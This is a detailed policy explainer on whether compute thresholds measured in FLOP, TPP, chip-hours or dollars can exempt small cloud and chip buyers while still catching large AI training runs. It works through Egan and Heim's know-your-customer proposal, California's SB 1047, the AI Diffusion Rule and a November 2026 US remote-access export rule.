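# Compute thresholds that exempt small buyers: can they single out large AI training runs?

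## What does a compute threshold measure, and to whom can it apply?

A compute threshold is an amount of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, above which a law or policy applies some rule. Some thresholds exempt small buyers. A customer who buys or rents less than the set amount has no new duties, while a larger customer may have to prove its identity, or its supplier may need a government license to serve it. Supporters argue that a single number can separate the few companies training the largest models from ordinary customers, because those companies use so much more compute than everyone else.

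### Training runs and the chips they need

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that produces those numbers from data. The computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far the output was from the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until it has worked through the data. Each example takes more arithmetic when the model has more parameters, so the total computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Using the trained model, which is called inference, takes further computation for every answer and runs on much the same chips.

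The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

No single chip can reach such a total in a practical amount of time. The Nvidia H100, a data-center chip often used for comparison, performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that speed, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to match the Grok 4 run. Real training runs well below peak speed because chips wait for data and for each other. At an assumed 40 percent of peak, the run would take about 40,000 chip-years, equivalent to 146,000 H100s working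 for 100 days.

A developer can train with fewer chips by running them longer, but only up to a point. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months (range six to 14) make poor economic sense, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that the developer would do better to start later with better ones. The length of leading runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year and should reach that limit around 2027. After that, a developer who wants a bigger run will have to add chips faster.

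### From one chip to a total

FLOP measures total computation, and FLOP/s measures the speed of computation. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both, which causes trouble in law because the two are as different as miles and miles per hour.

Speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to multiply, so one chip has several speeds. US export controls handle this with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which the Commerce Department defined in the Federal Register (2023):

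TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. If a chip gives different values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. The speed must also be the one for "dense" matrices, without the speedup from skipping some of the zeros, known as sparsity.

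For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, both with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its computing cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the dense speeds are half as high. The dense 16-bit speed is therefore 989.5 trillion, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The dense 8-bit speed gives the same result, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The chip's fastest 64-bit arithmetic, useful in scientific simulation, gives only 67 × 64 = 4,288, so it doesn't affect the chip's TPP. The number 1,979 is both the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it, so multiplying it by 16 gives twice the correct TPP.

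TPP is a speed, despite the "total" in its name. Aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips, so 1,000 H100s have about 15.8 million. Calculating an amount of computation also requires the time the chips run, usually counted in chip-hours (one chip used for one hour). Multiplying chip-hours by the hourly rental price per chip gives spending.

| Measure | What it counts | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | Speed | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits |
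| TPP | Speed weighted by bit length | 15,832 |
| Chip-hours | Time in use | 24 per day |
| FLOP | Total computation | At most 8.5 × 10¹⁹ per day at 16 bits |
| Dollars | Spending | $48 per day at an assumed $2 an hour |

Cloud companies already bill by the hour. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that a provider can therefore work out a customer's running total of FLOP without looking at the customer's code or data. This seems right, but the total is only an upper bound, because customers are billed for all the time they hold the chips, including time when the chips sit idle.

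A cutoff in FLOP always exempts the same amount of computation, but a fixed cutoff in chip-hours or dollars exempts more over time, because chips get faster and computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that hardware performance per dollar grows by about 35% each year. If rental prices followed, a fixed dollar exemption would cover about two and a half times as much computation after three years.

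Whether a threshold measures speed or total computation matters more than any of this. A cap on speed limits the total only over a stated period. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, 1,000 H100s perform about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP a day and pass 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that appears in European law, after about 290 days. Their aggregate TPP, a measure of speed, stays the same throughout.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international agreements limiting AI, tabulates the cutoffs in several proposals. Miotti's would regulate training above 10²⁵ FLOP and computing systems above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the speed of about 100 H100s. Aguirre's sets the same limit on total training compute but a speed limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Under Miotti's numbers, a system running at the speed limit would need more than three years to reach the total, longer than any sensible training run, so in practice the speed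 limit is the one that constrains developers. Under Aguirre's, it would need less than four months, so a developer could stay below the speed limit, train for half a year, and still exceed the limit on the total.

### Where a rule can attach

Many companies help supply the compute that an AI developer uses to train a model. A company such as Nvidia designs a chip, a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC manufactures it, and other firms package it and build it into servers. A data-center operator buys the servers. The operator may use them itself or act as a compute provider and rent them out, sometimes to a reseller that rents them out again.

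A chip seller knows who bought its chips and how many, but little about how they are later used. Egan and Heim point out that a government cannot take a chip back after export, whereas a cloud provider can see how much compute each customer uses and cut off access at any time. Only the developer knows for certain what the chips are computing.

The owner and the user of a chip are often different companies, so Epoch AI estimates ownership and use separately (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Cloud partners, including Microsoft and Oracle, own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A threshold on hardware purchases would therefore identify Microsoft and Oracle, and only a threshold on cloud rental would identify OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that trains on its own machines is a hardware buyer but not a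 cloud customer, so a rule for cloud companies would miss it unless the rule also covered in-house computing. Egan and Heim leave that extension open.

Resellers pose a problem because the provider may know only the reseller. An earlier US exemption for small chip purchases excluded sales through distributors, according to the government notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) covers both direct and indirect access, and it requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centers to investigate their customers. The Bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

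### Customers, models and developers

A customer threshold is a cutoff on what one customer buys, rents or spends. The November 2026 rule sets one by requiring a license when a data center gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). By the arithmetic above, 758 H100s are enough to exceed that. Below that level, the customer may use the chips for anything, and the threshold doesn't depend on how long the customer keeps them.

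A model threshold is a cutoff on the total compute used to train one model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has additional obligations (*Beyond Training*, 2026). The total includes compute from every provider the developer used to train the model.

A developer threshold is a cutoff based on the size of the company. For example, a law might apply only to AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, regardless of what they train or where they get their chips.

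Thresholds based on customers, models and revenue can classify the same company differently. A large firm that rents 10,000 chips to run a customer-service chatbot exceeds most customer thresholds but may never have trained a model. A small laboratory with rich backers could cross a model threshold with no revenue. The thresholds also differ in who can check them. A provider can check a customer threshold from its own records but would have to ask the customer about a model threshold, and accountants can check a revenue threshold.

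### What happens above the line

The mildest consequence is an identity check, which Egan and Heim model on banks' know-your-customer (KYC) rules. US banks must identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns or controls corporate customers, look more closely at risky customers, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government. Egan and Heim suggest that compute providers collect a company's registration papers, the names of its directors and owners, the general purpose of the computing, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets. They want providers to monitor usage continuously so that they can check a customer before it reaches the threshold. The check establishes who the customer is, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that it gives much weaker evidence of what the customer is doing, since the stated purpose is hard to verify.

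A threshold can also trigger a report to the government or a license requirement, in which case the transaction has to wait for official permission. Model thresholds more often lead to safety duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the main reason to use compute for these thresholds is that a developer can estimate it before training, while people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. A government can then ask for an audit before the run begins. Some proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* add a second, higher threshold above which training would be illegal.

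### Two ways to be wrong

A threshold can err by covering customers who should be exempt or by missing training runs that should be covered. To limit both errors, Egan and Heim ask for a level that captures the development of the most capable models while imposing as little as possible on everyone else. How much harm each error does depends on what the threshold triggers. A company wrongly placed above the threshold may spend an afternoon on an identity check, or it may lose a data-center contract while it waits for a license.

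What counts as an error also depends on the aim. If the aim is to find large training runs, a company that rents thousands of chips only for inference is a false alarm. For the Bureau of Industry and Security, the same company may be a correct hit, because the Bureau wants to keep certain foreign companies from running advanced models as well as from training them. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see, however much compute they use.

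Lowering a threshold reduces the number of missed runs but raises the number of false alarms. Chip export controls faced this tradeoff before anyone applied a threshold to cloud customers. After the first US controls of October 2022, Nvidia legally designed chips for China that stayed under the cutoffs, and officials believed those chips were nearly as good for training. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, infers that officials then wanted to lower the total processing performance (TPP) cutoff from 4,800 to 1,600. That change alone would have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-center chips that the government did not want to control. The Bureau of Industry and Security instead added two other tests, one for performance per square millimeter of silicon and one for whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers.

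## How could a threshold exempt nearly all customers and still cover a large training run?

A threshold is likely to misclassify many customers when many of them use an amount of compute close to it. If nearly every customer used either very little compute or a great deal, a regulator could set the threshold anywhere between the two groups and rarely misclassify anyone. The case for exempting small buyers depends on compute use being split roughly this way.

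### Egan and Heim's proposal

In 2023, after Microsoft had called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI, Egan and Heim described how a customer threshold for such checks could work. The provider would calculate each customer's total FLOP from the chip-hours billed and compare it with a cutoff. The cutoff would start at the compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. They cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. They expected this cutoff to cover only a handful of models, all from developers that could afford to comply.

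One weakness of using a running total as a trigger is that it shows a customer has reached the threshold only when it is too late for the provider to check them beforehand. Egan and Heim answer that a big run rarely takes a provider by surprise. A developer needs thousands of chips, prefers them in one tightly connected cluster, and has to ask for them in advance because they are scarce. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, which has its own reasons to check that the buyer can pay. Chips have stayed scarce, at least on and off. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, lists some H100 rentals as sold out from February to April 2026 in the price history in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

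For customers whose use grows gradually rather than through one large order, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so that the provider can start the checks early. A customer who reached the threshold without being checked would lose access.

For the biggest customers, the sales negotiation matters more than metering their compute use, because the warnings leave little time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the threshold were set at that level, a customer running 29,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would trigger the first warning after about 11 days and the second after 17, and would reach the threshold after 21. The four days after the second warning are long enough to look up a company in a register, but perhaps not to trace its owners through several shell companies.

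Egan and Heim also thought that few providers would have much to do, and named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as the kind of company affected. That list is now out of date. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX now rents chips to both Anthropic and Google, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) drew on H100 listings from 34 providers. Many of those 34 may be too small to host a GPT-4-scale run, which needs about 6,100 H100s to finish in 100 days.

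Under the proposal, government and industry would review the threshold regularly. Leading training runs were expected to keep doubling in size every six to 12 months, so a fixed threshold would cover more developers each year. Better algorithms might require a lower threshold, because developers could get the same results with less compute, while better defenses against the harms of AI might justify a higher one.

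### From FLOP to chip-hours and dollars

At 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. On November 28, 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the run would cost about $207 million.

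The same article put Nvidia's newer B200 at $9.52 an hour. The B200's dense 16-bit peak is about 2,250 trillion operations per second, a little over twice the H100's. At 40 percent of that speed, the run would need only 31 million chip-hours but would cost $294 million.

| Training run | H100 chip-hours | H100s for 100 days | Cost on H100s | Cost on B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.7 million | 290 | $2.1 million | $2.9 million |
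| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | 2,900 | $21 million | $29 million |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵) | 15 million | 6,100 | $43 million | $62 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | 29,000 | $207 million | $294 million |
| Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | 351 million | 146,000 | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion |

A small company that rents 64 H100s and runs them continuously for a year uses about 560,000 chip-hours, pays $1.7 million, and performs about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than 4 percent of the GPT-4 total. The Grok 4 run was more than 600 times as large. The best argument for a customer threshold is that a provider's estimate can be wrong by a factor of three or four in either direction without putting the small company above a GPT-4-scale threshold or the Grok 4 run below it.

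The threshold needs this tolerance because the conversion from chip-hours to FLOP is rough. The figure of 70 million H100-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP assumes that chips run at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak. A provider that counted every chip at full peak would record 10²⁶ FLOP after only 28 million hours. Developers also spend compute on experiments and repeated attempts, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times the final training run. Counting all of it at peak speed would give a total five to ten times the size of the final run. A provider could instead undercount training in 8-bit arithmetic, since an H100 can then do up to twice as many operations in the same billed hour. Unless the rule sets one conversion for all providers, two providers could calculate very different totals for identical customers.

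### How unequal is compute use?

A threshold could plausibly exempt nearly all customers, but no cloud provider appears to have published the share that a given threshold would exempt, or the distribution of AI-chip spending needed to calculate it. Egan and Heim predict a distribution with two peaks, in which most customers either stay far below the threshold or exceed it from the start. They infer this from the cost of large runs and the small number of companies that attempt them, not from usage records.

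Spending by the biggest customers supports the idea that a threshold could exempt nearly all customers and still cover a large training run. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the agreed capacity, and Google has a separate deal worth about $920 million a month, according to Sen. At those rates, Anthropic would spend $50 million, the estimated cost of GPT-4, in about 12 hours, and Google in less than two days. Both companies also use other suppliers. A business that rents a few dozen chips spends far less.

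There is much less evidence about customers who spend between about $1 million and $50 million a year. A company with a popular AI product, a drug company or a large university could easily fall in that range. The number of errors from a threshold in that range would depend on how many such customers exist, which nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know.

Large models are better documented than large customers. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the newest from about mid-2025. They came from 12 developers, including OpenAI with eight, Google with six and Anthropic with five. Only two of the numerical estimates exceed 10²⁶ FLOP: 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3 and a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Even if the list misses as many developers as it includes, the total of 24 would be a tiny fraction of the companies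 that rent AI chips. Some of these developers own much of their computing hardware, so a rule for cloud customers would cover even fewer.

The same list gives less support to the idea of a gap around the threshold. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models, and 12 of those estimates lie between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It names 22 more models that it believes fall below 10²⁵ FLOP but cannot confidently rule out. When a developer reveals too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often infers the compute from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A provider with billing records could estimate compute more accurately, but many models probably do lie close to the threshold.

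Training compute across notable models since 2010 has followed a heavy-tailed distribution, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A few models use enormous amounts of compute and many use far less, with no gap in between. This is consistent with Egan and Heim's two peaks, because most cloud customers never train a large model. But among companies that do train models, some will be close to the threshold wherever a regulator sets it.

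### A fixed threshold covers more models each year

By Epoch AI's count, developers trained only two models with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020 but released more than 40 in 2023. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would have singled out frontier models in 2020 but would have been nearly useless for that by 2025.

Epoch AI's 2025 report forecasts the same process for higher thresholds. It projects the largest training run of each year from expected investment, hardware prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it has been in the past, and counts how many models pass each threshold. On the median projection, about 30 notable models will have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528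 if it booms.

A threshold that rises with the largest runs is projected to cover far fewer models. In the median scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run, and in the boom scenario 56 do. Egan and Heim's scheme therefore needs regular review, without which a rule meant for a handful of developers would apply to a sizable industry within a few years. But raising the threshold also exempts training runs that would have counted as the most advanced in the world when the rule began.

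Some of the forecast's assumptions already look doubtful. The median scenario has the number of notable models growing by 18 percent a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer of them in 2025 than in 2024, and that the most advanced systems are increasingly concentrated in a small number of organizations. Both findings suggest that the number of customers above a high threshold may grow more slowly than Epoch AI projected. However, Epoch AI may undercount models, because it counts a model and all its later refinements as one and leaves out models that never become public. Stanford HAI also reports that developers increasingly withhold training details, so the outside counts that regulators need for deciding when to move a threshold will become less reliable.

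### Dollars, hours, chips or operations

Dollars are the simplest unit for a threshold, since every provider already adds up its invoices, but the amount of compute a dollar buys changes with rental prices. SemiAnalysis put the average H100 rental at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. Under a $50 million exemption, a customer could have bought about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the earlier price and 2.5 × 10²⁵ at the later one.

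In 2026 this drift reversed for most chips as rental prices rose. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives price increases since January of 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200. SemiAnalysis had the B200 at $3.68 an hour in April, when $50 million would have bought about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the November price of $9.52, the same amount bought about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two prices come from different indexes, so part of the difference may reflect method, but the price clearly rose.

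Rising prices can push a customer over a dollar threshold even if it uses the same amount of computing. Customers renewing multiyear rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). A company that had been paying $30 million could cross a $50 million threshold by renewing its contract for the same machines.

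Prices also vary between customers on the same day. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists rates from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. $50 million buys 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the lowest rate and 1.0 × 10²⁵ at the highest. Chips with the same peak speed can also differ in price. An H200 is as fast at peak as an H100 and has more memory, but EconoTimes put it at $6.88 an hour in late November, more than twice the H100's price.

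A dollar cutoff tends to be least generous to the small customers it is supposed to protect, because they pay more per hour and so reach the limit after less computing. Sen reports that SpaceX charged customers of its smaller clusters $15 or more an hour for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200's generation, until it cut the price to between $10 and $12, closer to the bulk rates of clients such as Anthropic.

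A threshold in chip-hours avoids the problem of prices but doesn't account for chip speed. GPT-4's training compute equals 15 million hours on H100s, and the same number of hours on B200s would yield more than twice as much computation. A regulator could correct this by weighting each type of chip by its speed, but the threshold would then effectively be a FLOP threshold.

When a threshold counts the chips a customer holds at once, the provider knows the number when it signs the contract and can act before the customer has computed anything. The US rule of November 2026 sets such a limit, equal to about 758 H100s or some 330 B200s. The limit adjusts for chip speed but not for how long the customer uses the chips. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds it but performs only about 1 percent of the computation used to train GPT-4, while a company with 750 H100s stays below it and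 could perform a third of GPT-4's training computation in nine months.

A threshold on total FLOP most closely matches what regulators care about, the size of the training run. It requires a fixed conversion from chip-hours to FLOP. The total also needs a time limit, because any steady customer would otherwise reach the threshold eventually. A company using 1,000 H100s only to answer its users' questions would pass the GPT-4 level in about 20 months. If the provider counted only the previous nine months, roughly the length of the longest training run that makes economic sense, a customer would need to average about 2,200 H100s to reach that level.

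A rule can use more than one unit. An order for several thousand chips could trigger the check at signing, and a rolling total in FLOP could catch customers who build up their usage more gradually. Egan and Heim expected providers to work in roughly this way in practice, and it seems better than using either measure alone.

### How low to set it

A high threshold exempts the most customers but can miss a training run that a developer spreads over several providers. If ten providers each supply a tenth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, each sees only 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-4. A developer may split a run without intending to evade the rule, for example by doing most of the work on its own chips and renting the rest, or by changing supplier halfway through. Deliberate splitting, known as structuring, is another reason for regulators to consider a lower threshold. At 10²⁴ FLOP,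 each of the ten providers would detect the customer after completing a tenth of its share.

10²⁴ FLOP costs only about $2.1 million on H100s, which many ordinary businesses could spend. The number of models above a threshold also grows quickly as the threshold falls. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of two models with estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, 33 at or above 10²⁵ and at least 324 above 10²³. These figures overstate the number of developers, since several companies trained more than one model. But they leave out customers who use that much compute without training a large model, and those customers may well be the majority at the lower levels.

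An identity check burdens a customer less than a license requirement does, so its threshold can be lower. Egan and Heim suggest that the government could require a light identity check for all cloud customers and a full investigation only near the frontier. The light check would let providers attach a name to each piece of a divided run, but small buyers would no longer be fully exempt.

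## Which rules have exempted small buyers of compute, and at what level?

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that resembled Egan and Heim's two-level scheme. Later that year, California's legislature passed a bill with a very high cutoff. The Commerce Department then issued two export rules with much lower cutoffs, in January 2025 and November 2026. Only the November 2026 rule is in force.

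### Identity checks for foreign cloud customers

The Commerce Department's proposal, published on January 29, 2024, would have required US cloud companies to identify every foreign customer. They would have had to record the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and find out who ultimately owned the account. They would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers did the same.

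The proposal did not exempt small customers. Its definition of a cloud product included free trials, so a foreign student testing one chip for an afternoon would have needed an identity check. The 2021 executive order behind the proposal allowed the Secretary of Commerce to exempt particular providers, types of account or customers. But the department offered exemptions only to providers with a good program for deterring abuse of their services, regardless of how much a customer used. The requirement would not have applied to American customers, but a provider would first have had to establish that they were American.

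A second duty did depend on scale. A provider that knew a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks would have had to report it to the department within 15 days. The department planned to publish a technical definition of such a model in a later notice. Until then, the definition came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster in a single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

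This was a model threshold that cloud companies would have had to apply to their customers. The proposal had no method for adding up one customer's use across providers, so a company hosting part of a training run would have had to judge from whatever it knew about the rest.

The department took comments until April 29, 2024, and had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration ended. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, which removed the temporary definition. The identity checks had a separate legal basis in the 2021 order, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term.

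### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, was mainly about developers of very large models, but one part covered companies that rent out computing clusters. None of the other three measures came as close to Egan and Heim's customer threshold. A cluster operator's duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model," which until 2027 meant a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning (further training) a covered model also counted if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

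At 40 percent of peak speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, and the lower figure for fine-tuning takes about 8,800. Nearly every cloud customer would have been exempt from both. For the few above the line, the operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much compute again
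- log the IP addresses from which the customer reached the machines
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The bill set no period over which to add up a customer's compute use. Under a literal reading, a company that rented 1,000 H100s continuously would have reached the compute figure after about eight years, although an operator would more likely have looked at one contract at a time. The bill also did not require operators to find out what a customer was renting elsewhere.

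The definition of a computing cluster was a bigger problem. Only operators of clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had these duties, but the bill didn't specify the bit length of the operations or whether to count the speedup from sparsity. Reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100s if dense 16-bit operations are counted, but only about 25,000 if 8-bit operations with sparsity are counted. A cluster of 29,000 H100s could finish a covered training run in 100 days, but whether its operator had to check the customer would have depended on which of Nvidia's published speeds a court accepted.

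Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly to using model size as a measure of risk, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. A year later California adopted SB 53, which regulates developers but does not require cluster operators to check their customers.

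### The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before President Biden left office. The rule would have required a license to ship advanced AI chips to any country, with some exceptions, and it added a control on the parameters of certain advanced models.

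One of the exceptions, Low Processing Performance, was for small orders. A final recipient could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips in a calendar year without a license, which the White House described as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs," according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This is consistent with the H100's 15,832 TPP, at which at most 1,699 chips fit under the limit. Buyers from China and other countries under US arms embargoes could not use the exception.

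According to the White House fact sheet on the rule, the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders fell in this category, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. The fact sheet included no percentage or supporting data, but the claim is plausible because few organizations need 1,700 data-center chips in a year. However, the claim is about the number of orders, and those orders could make up a small share of the chips.

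The limit applied to each calendar year, so a buyer could have taken 1,699 H100s in December and another 1,699 in January. Running together at 40 percent of peak, those chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under three months. One seller's records would also not show what the buyer had received from other sellers.

Small orders also did not count toward the caps that the rule set for most countries. A typical cap was 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Thirty buyers in one country, each ordering just under the small-order limit, could together have received more than that in a single year without a license. To enforce that limit, the government would have needed to know whether the thirty buyers were really separate.

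The worldwide license requirement never took practical effect. Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Shortly before that date, the head of the Bureau told enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. As a result, no one ever needed the exception, and there is no record of how well the limit would have worked.

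The November 2026 rule formally removed both the worldwide requirement and the exception, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. It also added a license requirement for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with no equivalent exception for small orders. A Malaysian university could have bought 100 H100s without a license under the Diffusion Rule's exception, but its supplier now needs one. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent company are exempt if the supplier sends the Bureau monthly reports.

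### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

The other main part of the November 2026 rule applies to customers who rent access to chips instead of buying them. US rules already barred companies with headquarters in China from buying the most advanced AI chips without a license, wherever they wanted to install them. But the Bureau had advised in January 2009 that cloud computing fell outside its export rules, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

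As the controls on sales tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review attributes this largely to data centers built to rent computing power to Chinese companies, and adds that smugglers probably took some of the chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the United States is criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

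The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. ("Super Intelligence" in the title simply means AI. A recent executive order replaced the one term with the other in federal documents.)

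### How the remote-access rule works

Exporters of advanced AI chips, or of servers containing them, now need a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes. The 22 include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The Bureau decides applications case by case.

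All other customers are exempt, however much they rent. A German company renting 50,000 H100s in a Norwegian data center needs no license under this part of the rule, unless it is using them on behalf of a covered company. The data center's operator still has to find out who its customers are, because the chip seller must be able to show the Bureau how the operator screens them. If the operator refuses to explain its screening or cannot, the rule presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use.

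The license requirement still applies after the sale. If an operator in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the Bureau treats the change of use as a transfer even though no machine has moved, and the operator needs a license for it. So that this can be enforced, sellers who ship without a license must give each recipient a detailed notice stating the cutoff and the recipient's duty to get authorization before crossing it, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

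The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, National Law Review notes, because chips installed there have never left the country. A Chinese company could apparently rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the new requirement, while renting 758 in Malaysia would trigger it. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required at least an identity check for the Virginia customer.

### What 12 million TPP permits

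The Bureau did not publish a conversion from the cutoff into numbers of chips. By National Law Review's calculation, the following amounts are just enough to exceed it:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

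A covered company can therefore use 757 H100s without anyone needing a license under the new cutoff. At their 16-bit peak, those chips perform 757 × 989.5 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second. At 40 percent of peak, or about 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, they would perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days and 9.4 × 10²⁴ in a year, just under the EU's figure of 10²⁵. At the late November price of $2.95 per chip per hour, using them would cost $5.4 million for 100 days or about $20 million for the year.

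Matching Grok 4 at that rate would take more than 50 years, so the cutoff would prevent a covered company from training a model as large as today's largest at one foreign data center without a license.

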